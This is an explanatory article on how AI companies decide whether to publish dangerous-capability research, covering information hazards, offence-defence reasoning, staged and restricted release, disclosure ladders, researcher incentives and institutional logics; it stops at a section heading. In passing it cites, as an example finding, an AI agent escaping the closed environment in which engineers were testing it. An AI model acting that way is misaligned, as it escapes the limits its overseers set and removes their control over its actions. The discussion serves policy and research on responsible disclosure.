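# Publication norms for dangerous-capability research at AI companies

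## Dangerous-capability research and the norms proposed for publishing it

Publication norms are a research field's shared expectations about what its members publish, in how much detail, when and to whom. In artificial intelligence (AI), the norm has long been openness. Researchers post papers online, often before peer review, and many also release code and data, so that others can check the work and build on it. Nobody has a reason to object to this for most results, but some results could help someone do serious harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now routinely produce such results because they test their own systems for dangerous abilities.

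An AI company that studies dangerous capabilities has reasons both to publish its results and to withhold them. Its scientists build their reputations on papers, it sells the systems those papers describe, and it usually declares a mission of preventing harm from AI. When it withholds a result, it may be protecting the public, a trade secret, or both, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### What the research covers

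Dangerous-capability research is work that creates, measures or reports an AI system's ability to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons design or actions outside its authorised limits. A company's security staff might test how far a model can break into a practice copy of a corporate network, which measures an ability the model already has. Chemists might use a model built for designing medicines to propose toxic molecules instead, which comes closer to creating an ability. Engineers might also report something nobody set out to study, such as how an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got out of the closed environment in which they were testing it.

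*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the safety of advanced AI, also lists nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation and skill at AI research itself as dangerous capabilities. It reports that, as of mid-2025, tests could not rule out a given harmful capability. A company's claim that its model lacks a dangerous skill is therefore only as reliable as the effort made to draw that skill out, and readers can judge the effort only if the company describes it. Such descriptions usually appear in a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, which normally comes out with the model.

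Describing dangerous-capability research can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information because someone may use it to do harm. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2011 definition appears in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. Scientists ordinarily have a duty to be accurate and complete, but accuracy and completeness make a hazardous paper more useful to someone who wants to do harm.

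### Four things to release, and who might receive them

Suppose the model in the hacking test does break into the practice network. The company can then release or withhold four things separately. The first is the statement that the model can do this. The second is the evidence, which includes scores, logs, the number of attempts and anything else that lets an outsider check the statement. The third is the method, meaning the prompts, tools or extra training that brought the ability out. The fourth is the model itself, above all its weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can run.

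Partnership on AI's online guidance for researchers describes how risk can vary within each part of a publication. Code that trains a model on a single processor carries much less risk than code that distributes training over hundreds. A developer can let people use a model through an online interface, with a cap on how often they query it, without releasing the weights. Partnership on AI also warns that in some cases even the news that a new capability exists could be dangerous. On methods, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as being of mutual interest, so that even rivals might share it, but says that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to testing for them, could be sensitive.

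Scientific insights, code and model weights each help a different kind of attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reason that an insight is most useful to highly skilled people who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code is most useful to less skilled people, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights are most useful to people who lack the money to train a model.

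Timing is a separate choice. In a staged release, a developer publishes a model or result in steps, checking for misuse between them. Partnership on AI lists several other patterns. Researchers can wait until safeguards exist, announce a fixed date in advance, or hold off until an outside event, such as a rival's imminent publication. They can also promise to reconsider on a set day, which does not commit them to publishing.

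The audience can also vary, from the public to a single government or one of its agencies. Between these are journalists, the maker of a flawed product, other AI developers, independent experts, and researchers whom the company has vetted individually. Giving a model, data or a method only to vetted people or organisations is called restricted access.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of how a developer builds and trains its models. Risk assessments, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities would go to governments, other developers and independent experts. To prevent free-riding, a developer would receive such reports only if it contributed its own. Three of the ten authors were at Google DeepMind or did the work there, and the scheme spares companies from showing commercially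 sensitive details to rivals. Kolt and colleagues concede that some information is hard to classify, since a new technique for keeping a model under control is both a safety measure and a commercial capability. They offer no precise rule for sorting such cases.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about modelling how AI could cause harm, describes similar views. Participants favoured sharing broad insights widely and reserving detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the threats shown to each audience to depend on its security clearance or legal mandate.

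### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, and both sides in the dispute that followed took their vocabulary from computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker, waits for a repair and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether this practice also suits AI. They took the idea of an offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, from international relations and applied it to knowledge. On their account, disclosure makes misuse worse when the knowledge helps attackers more than defenders.

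How much publication helps attackers depends largely on what they would have had anyway. It adds little if they could have worked the result out themselves or learned it from each other. Researchers often also argue that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That is a fair question for a field, but it may be less persuasive to a company that expects a rival's paper next month, since withholding its own paper would lose it the credit and delay public release by only four weeks. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, treat whether withholding helps in such cases as one of the real disagreements in the debate. They reply to sceptics that even a delay can make a substantial difference if it gives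 defenders time to prepare.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. They have to find the work and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or know-how that the paper does not supply. A paper may contain nearly everything they need or only one ingredient among many. Defensive research can help them too, because they can learn from a detector's design how to evade it. Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the result but could not have discovered it themselves. Even if a hostile state could have done the research itself, the risk of publishing also depends on the many less capable wrongdoers.

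The same questions apply to defenders, including whether they would have known already. A warning is very valuable when it exposes one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but has almost no value when there is a single obvious way to abuse the technology. Large platforms employ their own AI researchers, so the most important defenders may learn little from a paper that teaches a small-time fraudster a lot. The value of publishing also depends on how many more people will start working on a solution once the problem is public.

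None of this helps if no solution exists or if the solution cannot spread. In software, a programmer can often write a patch, a small correction to the code, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, or at once if the flaw was in a website. Publishing a flaw after its patch is ready therefore does little harm, and the general practice of publishing flaws keeps programmers alert.

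In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Someone would have had to replace the locks by hand, building by building. He came from computer security, where publishing was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Other cases are worse. Some viruses have no vaccine, so a paper on how to make such a virus may give defenders nothing to work with, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

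Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which makes it harder to fix than a software flaw and more like a flaw in physical locks. By the time they wrote, criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is old, useful and hard to give up. Automatic detection might help, but it would require monitoring calls and would sometimes mistake real people for machines. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. It is also hard to know whom to warn. A software flaw can be reported to the software's owner, but realistic fake video, an example from Partnership on AI, exploits human eyesight, which nobody is responsible for fixing.

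Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reach this by comparing fields, without measuring anything, so the conclusion is best taken as a reason to stop assuming that disclosure helps. They also leave out the other benefits of open science, including economic growth and outsiders' ability to see what laboratories are doing, so a result that fails their test could still deserve publication.

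These factors give different results for the three examples. They seem to weigh against publishing the toxic-molecule study, because a poison cannot be patched and the defensive lesson, that a medical model can be repurposed to design poisons, can be taught without any of the molecules. Publishing the agent's escape seems easier to justify. The escape is closer to an accident than an attack, and Shevlane and Dafoe note that the main remedy for unintended harms may be to fix the technology itself, before or after publication. Other developers who read the report can fix the same flaw in their own test environments. The hacking test is the hardest to judge. Whoever owns the affected software can patch each flaw the model finds, and these patches work as well as any others. But no one can patch the model's skill at finding flaws, and someone who obtains the model can keep using it for as long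 as flaws turn up faster than they are repaired.

### The proposed norms and the objections to them

Researchers were already looking for publication norms before GPT-2. In 2018, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" urged AI researchers to let the possibility of misuse shape what they work on, and to warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. It also offered publication options for study: researchers could assess risks before publishing in especially sensitive areas, companies could offer a capability as a central service while keeping the technical details private, and trusted organisations could share some results among themselves. It warned companies not to cite misuse when their real motive is competition, and said that anyone who adopts a more closed practice should state the reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them.

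The following year, Whittlestone and Ovadya gave the debate a simple structure by dividing release into content, timing and distribution. They also set out the objection that if the leading laboratories stop sharing, control over AI drifts towards a few rich research groups and countries. People without computing power suffer most, because a small university group cannot train its own version of a withheld model as a well-funded laboratory can. Yet releasing the weights would help poorly funded attackers as well as poorly funded defenders. Restricted access partly answers the objection by letting selected outsiders study the model, though vetting them takes staff and invites complaints of gatekeeping. Whittlestone and Ovadya also argue that an established process for deciding what to hold back would give the decisions legitimacy and make it harder for laboratories to use the risk of misuse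 as a pretext for withholding work. But Partnership on AI worries that if internal review becomes an industry standard, small organisations will struggle to afford it.

Partnership on AI made the most comprehensive set of recommendations, dividing six among three groups. Individual researchers should state in their papers what the work adds, why they did it, what it might lead to, and how much computation it took. Reporting computation helps others estimate who could repeat the work, including attackers. Researchers should also make discussing consequences a normal part of research. Research leaders should review possible consequences early, when it is still easy to change course, and should commend staff who point out risks. Conferences and journals should expect papers to engage seriously with consequences, and should run a separate review, with experts from several disciplines, to decide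 whether a paper is too risky to publish in full. If so, the options include cutting passages, staged release, and giving code only to vetted people.

The reason for keeping the two reviews apart is that authors will stop admitting to dangers if reviewers reject papers because of them. Partnership on AI acknowledges other ways its advice could misfire. It asks authors to reflect more when their papers contribute more, which gives them a motive to play down their contribution. A thorough discussion of misuse may serve as instructions for criminals, so a journal might have to require the discussion and then redact it. Companies might write at length about minor risks to draw attention away from their core business.

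A more basic objection is that any restriction reduces scrutiny. Colleagues cannot find the mistakes in a result they cannot reproduce, and researchers who discuss their work only within their own laboratory are prone to groupthink. Partnership on AI accepts this and starts from a presumption of openness, with partial release as the exception. Restrictions could also drive research out of sight. If review is slow, researchers may avoid it, and a young scientist who needs publications may choose an employer that has no review at all. The suggested remedy is a faster process for work that is plainly low-risk. For researchers who fear losing credit during a delay, Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code that does not reveal the text but can later prove that it existed on that date. The hash would protect a claim to priority, but others still could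 not check the work during the delay.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out the most detailed recent scheme. The paper concerns research on whether AI systems are safe and do what people intend, and its most relevant part here is a disclosure ladder with four levels.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the evaluation procedure, aggregate results and a summary of known uncertainties |
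| L1, public with redactions | Public material without the prompts, weights or attack details that would pass on the capability, plus a logged reason |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders who repeat the tests or attack the system, under agreed terms |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now; the material itself once risks fall or safeguards exist |

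The proposal separates openness about evidence from openness about capability. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but keep the synthesis route to themselves. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would review each restriction. Its members would sign a form stating who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm is, what safeguards are feasible, which level applies, and when to revisit the decision. A public log would record the restriction and the members' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction before a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new to the case.

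This directly answers the worry that "information hazard" becomes a polite term for secrecy, but it has gaps. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company's internal safety team may replace the outside expert, although claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk or justifies deployment still require a named external reviewer. The levels also do not form a single scale, since L2 concerns audience and L3 concerns time, and a company could well want both. A more serious gap is that every restriction leaves a public trace, so the ladder has no place for a finding whose existence is itself the hazard, a case Partnership on AI thought possible. The omission could be defended because a company allowed to conceal a capability entirely could also hide the fact that it had withheld anything.

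Navaie offers some evidence that researchers need such a code. He assessed ten alignment papers and found none whose central claim had been independently verified. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, the two on safety evaluation scored zero for transparency. Both samples are tiny and Navaie did most of the scoring, so the results only suggest where to look for problems. He calls the code a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention.

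### Which norms bind anyone

Very few of the proposed norms bind companies. The 2018 options, the white paper's six recommendations and the ladder are all advice, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty beyond criticism.

Conferences have some power over what researchers publish because they can reject papers. Two leading AI conferences have set ethics rules: NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact with every submission in 2020, and ICLR adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) welcomed the NeurIPS requirement and recommended adopting it everywhere, but warned that it would backfire if authors treated the statement as a stamp of ethical approval to add at the end. Conference rules apply only to submissions, so a company can announce a dangerous capability in a blog post or system card without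 a conference's approval.

A company can set internal rules for what its staff publish. Google said in 2019, in a statement quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya, that it reviews research for possible abuse before making it available. But companies seldom publish the details of such reviews, as Partnership on AI observed, so outsiders can rarely tell how strict the reviews are, or how much and at what stage they consider harm to society. The white paper adds that legitimate reasons for withholding research are hard to distinguish from the protection of valuable intellectual property.

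Navaie explains the general weakness as a coordination problem. A laboratory that takes on the burden of disclosure and hostile checking alone falls behind competitors that do not. He proposes shifting this burden through conferences, regulation, and funders who would set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute high-profile claims. He concedes that none of these removes the disadvantage for a company that competes purely on capability. Fear of liability also discourages disclosure. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report a risk, because without them a company may have strong reasons to suppress what it knows.

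The firmest precedents for binding restrictions on publication come from other fields. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit results to an authority before publication, to help verify an international agreement limiting AI research. It cites two American statutes. The Atomic Energy Act makes information on the design of nuclear weapons secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of patent applications that bear on national security. Neither creates a general system for reviewing AI papers. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require some developers to report on their systems to regulators, but AI companies still largely decide for themselves what to publish.

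## What companies and researchers gain and lose by publishing

AI companies largely decide for themselves what to publish, so their decisions depend on what they and their researchers expect to gain or lose. Their interests often conflict, because a researcher usually benefits from public credit for a result, while the employer may earn more if nobody else learns of it. Economists have studied this conflict since the 1990s, but mostly among biologists and in drug companies, so their findings may not all apply to AI.

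### Credit, careers and pay

Scientists work partly for credit. The sociologist Robert Merton, and later the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, described a bargain in which whoever publishes a discovery first gets the credit for it and in return gives up control over what others do with it. The rewards listed in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) include citations, a reputation among colleagues, posts at prestigious institutions and money for more research. Those who publish second get very little, so teams race each other, which Merton used to explain why several groups so often announce the same discovery at nearly the same time. A researcher whose employer holds back a paper for six months therefore risks losing the credit permanently.

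Publishing also helps AI researchers get hired. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* uses data on 150,000 computer scientists to compare researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Researchers who moved then published fewer papers. Company restrictions could explain that, but so could product work or a loss of interest in publishing once it had helped them get the job.

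If scientists value publishing, they should accept lower pay from an employer that allows it. This is hard to detect because the best scientists command high salaries and also tend to work where they can publish. Stern therefore compared job offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed biologists looking for permanent research posts, and he kept the 66 who had received at least two research offers, 166 offers in all. Permission to publish made almost no difference to salary when he pooled all the offers, but when he compared each biologist's own offers, employers that allowed publishing offered roughly 25 per cent less. That is about $15,000 a year on the average offer of a little over $60,000.

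That is a large sum, and the evidence for it is thin. Only 123 of the offers had usable salary data. More than nine in ten jobs allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on the few that did not. When Stern left out university posts, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. His figure is also a net effect, because firms that take part in open science may learn of discoveries earlier and share some of the resulting profit with their staff, which would raise pay.

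Later work suggests that people differ widely from this average. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. Candidates wanted more pay in return if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society, and less if they cared about money. Those who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions also wanted more to give up publishing, and they required higher pay even in jobs that allowed it.

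In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach point out that a secretive firm can avoid paying a large premium by hiring people who do not mind secrecy, some of whom regard writing papers as a burden. But the most able scientists tend to mind secrecy most, so the firm may end up with a weaker staff. Sauermann and Roach also suspect that an employer saves money only temporarily by letting scientists publish if those scientists do so mainly to advance their careers, since they may use their papers to get a raise or a better job elsewhere.

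An AI company that restricts publication should therefore expect to lose some of its best researchers, as Google DeepMind reportedly did after it tightened its rules, while many of their colleagues will hardly notice the restrictions. The size of the effect is unknown. None of these wage studies covers today's AI researchers, and salary offers to biologists in 1998 are a poor guide to how much extra a company competing for scarce AI staff would have to pay researchers who can't publish.

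### What the company gains and loses

Employers have their own reasons to publish. For *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) interviewed several AI companies about those reasons. At ServiceNow, a business-software company with a 55-person AI research group, the head of research said the group's work proves to potential customers and recruits that the company is serious about AI. Cohere, a Canadian developer, released a language model covering 101 languages, built with thousands of independent researchers. Cohere's research head said this improved the company's commercial model in Arabic, Korean and Chinese.

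Publishing research on dangerous capabilities can be unusually direct advertising. If a company reports that its model finds software flaws that human experts missed, the report is a warning, but it also gives every business with software to protect a reason to consider buying the model. Publication may also win the trust of regulators, who might be more lenient with a developer that reports problems early. If other developers adopt a company's tests for dangerous capabilities as the standard, the company has a head start in passing them.

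The most obvious drawback of publishing is that rivals read the paper too. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) measured this effect by looking at which patents cited each of 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015. Firms produced more research when their own patents drew on it and less when rivals' patents did. In their 2020 working paper, they add that citations from rivals grew faster over the period than firms' citations of their own research, which may help explain why companies shifted money from research towards development.

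The study measures research by publications, so it cannot fully distinguish firms that stop doing research from those that continue without publishing. The difference matters for safety because a company that privately studies how its model might help hackers can at least fix the model, whereas if it cancels the study, nobody learns about the problem, including the company. Still, one would expect the basic finding, that firms cut back when competitors benefit, to apply to AI companies, since they sell very similar products. Some critics say this pattern extends to safety research.

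Companies do not always lose when rivals learn what they know. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), where GPT stands for "general-purpose technology", argues that a large firm can afford to give away an AI model if the technology has very many uses and the firm keeps its advantage in specialised products built on top. This seems to explain why a company might release a model better than why it would report that the model is dangerous.

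A dangerous-capability result can also make a company's product look bad. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes behaved very strangely. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on them, although an account of the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour would have helped other researchers. The episode doesn't show whether Microsoft wanted to protect the product or was busy and saw no reason to write a report.

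A paper showing that a company knew its model could help an attacker may also create legal risk, since anyone who later sues over an attack could use it as evidence. Silence is legally risky too if the company should have warned people, so a lawyer could advise either way, though a published paper is much easier for a claimant to find than unpublished findings.

These worries extend to other people's research. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their systems, because they worried about trade secrets. Evaluators need the developer's permission to access a model before release, so the developer can make limits on publication a condition of access, which can keep outside researchers' findings from being published.

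### How employers and scientists settle the matter

Gans, Murray and Stern (2013), in *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, model the decision as a negotiation between one scientist and one firm. The scientist wants money and recognition. The firm wants profit, and it fears that published details will help a competitor enter its market. They bargain over the wage, over how much to publish and over whether to take out a patent. Under the model's assumptions, they choose whatever makes their joint gain largest:

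*joint gain = value of publication to the scientist + monopoly profit − cost of the research − (chance that a rival enters × profit lost if it does)*

The wage does not appear because it only moves money from one party to the other, but it determines who pays for openness. If the firm and the scientist have equal bargaining power, the scientist's wage falls by half the value they place on publishing plus half the profit the firm expects to lose from it. In practice, this would look like Stern's wage discount.

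In the model by Gans and colleagues, the firm and scientist can keep everything secret, publish without a patent, patent without publishing, or both patent and publish. Patenting and publishing each make the other more attractive, even though patents restrict use and papers invite it. A patent already discloses part of the invention, so a paper on the same material gives away little more. If the patent also keeps imitators out, the firm has less to fear from anything else in the paper. Stronger patents can therefore lead to more publishing. Drug companies, which have strong patents and publish a lot, fit the model well, but Gans and colleagues built it partly to explain them, so they are not much of an independent test.

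Patents can protect a drug company's published findings, but AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance, according to the AI researcher Nur Ahmed, quoted in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on how little AI start-ups publish. Another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla, points to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google staff published in 2017. Google patented some aspects of it, but nobody pays Google for it. OpenAI used the published design to build the models behind ChatGPT and became one of Google's main competitors as a result.

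If patents protect AI methods badly, the model predicts more secrecy, unless researchers' desire to publish is strong enough to outweigh the loss. Patents protect findings about danger even less, because a company can hardly patent the discovery that its AI system can break into a network. The model also includes only two parties in the negotiation, which leaves out people the result could help protect or attack.

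### How much AI companies publish

Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi that all the major laboratories published all the time before ChatGPT showed how much money there was in selling models instead. The figures support part of this account.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since. The decline seems to have begun before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so that release probably doesn't fully explain it. The industry papers that still appear document their methods better than before. One explanation is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a commercial advantage, so they lose little by sharing the code and data.

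*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It counts AI preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) and estimates that the number written only by industry authors rose by about 105 per cent in 2024 and another 20 per cent in 2025. Many preprints do not state where their authors work, so the estimates rely on a sample-based correction. Both findings can be true. Industry's share can fall even as it writes more papers, because academics have also increased their output, and a company that avoids conferences may still post preprints. "Industry" also covers thousands of firms, most of which do not build the most capable models.

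*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,527 papers on generative AI by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI between 2020 and March 2025. Other researchers had cited these papers an average of 78 times each, far more than they cited papers from leading American universities. The companies were still publishing, and if they stopped, the field would lose some of its most widely used work.

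Younger companies contribute much less. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, a team led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University examined 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at over $1 billion, and found that 166 had never led a research paper. In 2025 the group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers. OpenAI received 39 per cent of the group's citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 people had written five or more of the papers. The team found no relationship between a company's valuation and its number of papers (correlation 0.017), so if papers bring commercial benefits, investors do not seem to price them in.

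The study was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. As 许 notes, it left out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their results. It would also leave out most system cards, so a company could publish a hundred pages on its model's ability to help with cyberattacks without raising its score.

Counting papers also doesn't show what companies leave out of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. OpenAI's score fell from 49 in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Meta's fell by 23 points, partly because it disclosed less about its newer models. It published no technical report for Llama 4, whereas its report for Llama 2 had described which uses Meta permitted and prohibited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the leading laboratories have stopped disclosing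 how many parameters their models have, a basic measure of size that they used to disclose routinely.

The data suggest that leading companies still publish a good deal of research but reveal less about the models they sell. None of these sources counts dangerous-capability findings separately. Even if they did, they could not show how many such findings companies withhold, because nobody outside the companies knows the total.

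### A worked example with invented numbers

Take the hacking test again: the model has broken into the practice network, and the company is deciding whether to publish a full paper. All the figures here are invented and can be read as millions of dollars. The company publishes if this sum is above zero:

*H + R + bD − C − mM*

H is what the company gains in hiring, and R is what it gains in reputation. D is the benefit to society from better defences, and b is the share of that benefit the company receives. C is what the company loses to rivals. M is the damage from misuse, and m is the share of that damage the company bears, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

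Let H + R be 5, D 30, b 0.05, C 4, M 20 and m 0.1. The sum is 5 + 1.5 − 4 − 2 = 0.5, so the company publishes, but by a small margin. The table shows how the result changes when some of the numbers change. Its last column gives the effect on everyone else, simplified to D − M.

| Case | D | C | M | Company's sum | Decision | D − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30 | 4 | 20 | 0.5 | Publish | +10 |
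| Rivals would gain more | 30 | 6 | 20 | −1.5 | Withhold | +10 |
| Little use to defenders or rivals | 5 | 1 | 20 | 2.25 | Publish | −15 |

A company may withhold a useful result because a competitor would profit from it. If the company cites safety, it is giving the wrong reason, because the decision did not depend on how dangerous the result was. A company may also publish something harmful because the harm falls mostly on other people and there is no trade secret to protect.

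With these figures, making companies pay for more of the damage backfires. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the company's payoff in the starting case drops to −0.5 and it withholds the useful paper. Its payoff from the harmful paper is still 1.25, so it goes on publishing that one. Liability would have to exceed 21 per cent of the damage to stop it. Rewarding useful disclosure works better here. If b rises above 0.1, the company publishes the useful result even when rivals would gain more from it. A company that fully acted on a safety mission would count all of D and M as its own, setting b and m to 1, and would decide correctly in all three cases.

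Partial release changes the sum again. Suppose a short summary, with scores but no method, keeps 4 of the 5 points of hiring and reputation but cuts D to 10, C to 2 and M to 5. The sum is 4 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = 2, which is higher than the sum for the full paper even with the starting figures. The net benefit to other people falls from 10 to 5. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore often prefer to announce that a capability exists and withhold the details, and a careful company would do the same if the details were dangerous.

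The formula is hard to test because outsiders cannot observe most of its terms. Someone can make any past decision look like a net gain by picking a suitable value for reputation or for losses to rivals, so the formula does not explain why a company made the decision it did. Testing whether companies publish when they benefit from it requires changes that outsiders can see, such as a company becoming more secretive when a rival catches up, even though its own results are no more dangerous than before.

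## What theories of institutional logics predict

People in the same company may disagree about what counts as a gain, which a sum of gains and losses does not take into account. A scientist may regard an unpublished result as wasted work, while a manager values it because no competitor has it. Sociologists explain such disagreements with institutional logics, which are shared sets of goals, rules and standards of success that people in an organisation use to judge decisions. If this explanation is right, publication decisions depend partly on whose standards prevail inside a company, and two companies that stand to gain equally from a paper may decide differently.

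### Logics in society and in science

The sociologists Roger Friedland and Robert Alford set out the idea of institutional logics in a 1991 essay, which Friedland (2012) called a "screed" against theories that explain social life by interest and power alone. On the institutional view, people's interests come partly from the institutions around them. *Dynamics of Organizational Practices and Identities* (Thornton, Ocasio and Lounsbury 2012) quotes the pair's example of voting, which is both a way for people to control those who rule them and a ritual through which they act out the idea of democracy. Similarly, publishing a paper earns a scientist credit and is also part of what being a scientist means.

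Thornton and colleagues add that changes in everyday practice can shift the logic behind it. An AI company that stopped publishing for a few years might therefore find it hard to resume, because staff who joined in the meantime would regard secrecy as normal.

Scholars have described competing logics in many trades. Sauermann and Stephan (2013), in *Conflicting Logics*, mention architecture, where aesthetics competes with efficiency, and educational publishing, where editors' judgement competes with the market. In science, the academic logic rewards being first to publish, openness and peer review. The commercial logic rewards revenue, advantage over rivals and control of knowledge. Perkmann, McKelvey and Phillips, in *Protecting Scientists from Gordon Gekko*, compare what the two logics mean for research, roughly as follows.

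| | Academic logic | Commercial logic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of research | New knowledge | Solving problems and developing products |
| Who chooses projects | The scientists | Managers |
| What happens to results | Scientists publish them without restriction | The firm uses them, often in confidence |
| What individuals gain | Reputation across the field | Recognition inside the organisation |

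The two logics can clash in public. In 1999 the University of California at Berkeley accepted $25 million from the agribusiness arm of the drug company Novartis to fund its department of plant and microbial biology. Academics at Berkeley and elsewhere protested that the deal would undermine the independence of science.

AI companies usually add a safety mission to the academic and commercial logics, and its implications for publishing depend on the paper. Someone who takes the mission seriously would want to publish a paper that warns of a dangerous capability, as the academic logic favors, but withhold one that explains how to produce it, as the commercial logic favors.

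### Organisations that follow more than one logic

A hybrid organisation must satisfy two or more institutional logics at once, as a company does when it employs scientists to do publishable research. Perkmann and colleagues distinguish blended hybrids, where the logics mix throughout the organisation, from structural hybrids, where different logics dominate in different departments. A Western bank becomes a structural hybrid when it sets up a separate unit for Islamic banking, which rules out charging interest on loans.

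Besharov and Smith (2014) classified hybrid organisations by how central each logic is to the organisation's work and how compatible the actions are that the logics require. Vogelgsang (2022) uses this classification in *When creativity gets you fired* to explain that satisfying everyone is hardest when several logics are central and require incompatible actions. The table applies the two dimensions to an AI company, with invented examples.

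| | The logics agree | The logics conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both are central | A paper on a new safety test wins scientific credit and impresses customers | A paper on a new training method would win credit but help rivals |
| One is marginal | A sales-driven company lets a few staff publish because it costs nothing | A small research group wants to publish and has little power to insist |

A single company can face all four situations in the same month. The balance can also change over time. If a research institute starts paying for its computers from product sales, the commercial logic becomes more central, even if its scientists' views on openness stay the same.

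Hiring affects how well a hybrid copes. Battilana and Dorado (2010) studied two microfinance lenders, which combined a social purpose with commercial banking. As Perkmann and colleagues summarise the study, a shared identity helped such lenders avoid splitting into factions, and creating that identity depended on whom they hired and how they trained their staff. By this reasoning, an AI company that recruits established professors and experienced sales managers is hiring people already committed to different logics, and will have to work harder to create a shared identity.

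Pache and Santos (2013) described selective coupling, in which an organisation adopts some practices whole from each logic instead of compromising between them. An AI company that wants credibility with both scientists and investors could publish its safety tests in full, with data and code, which scientists would recognise as proper science, and keep its training methods entirely secret, which investors would recognise as proper business. A compromise would be to publish every paper with the important details missing, which might satisfy neither group.

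Decoupling means keeping a formal policy for outsiders while everyday practice follows different rules. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why it is common. Organisations adopt departments and procedures that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy, money and protection from blame, whether or not they improve the work. A company may commission economic analyses that nobody reads, and if its plans fail, the managers can cite the analyses as proof that they were careful. Following such procedures strictly often makes the work less efficient, so organisations let everyday practice depart from the formal rules.

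On this account, the gap should be widest where outsiders cannot judge the product. Customers can inspect a car and a court can condemn it, but Meyer and Rowan remark that legal action cannot so easily discredit a high-school graduate. They group research and development units with schools because the output of both is hard to appraise. They also note that powerful organisations help to write the rules they are judged by, as carmakers do when they lobby over legal standards. AI companies that draft their own safety policies are in a similar position.

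### Studies of scientists in industry and universities

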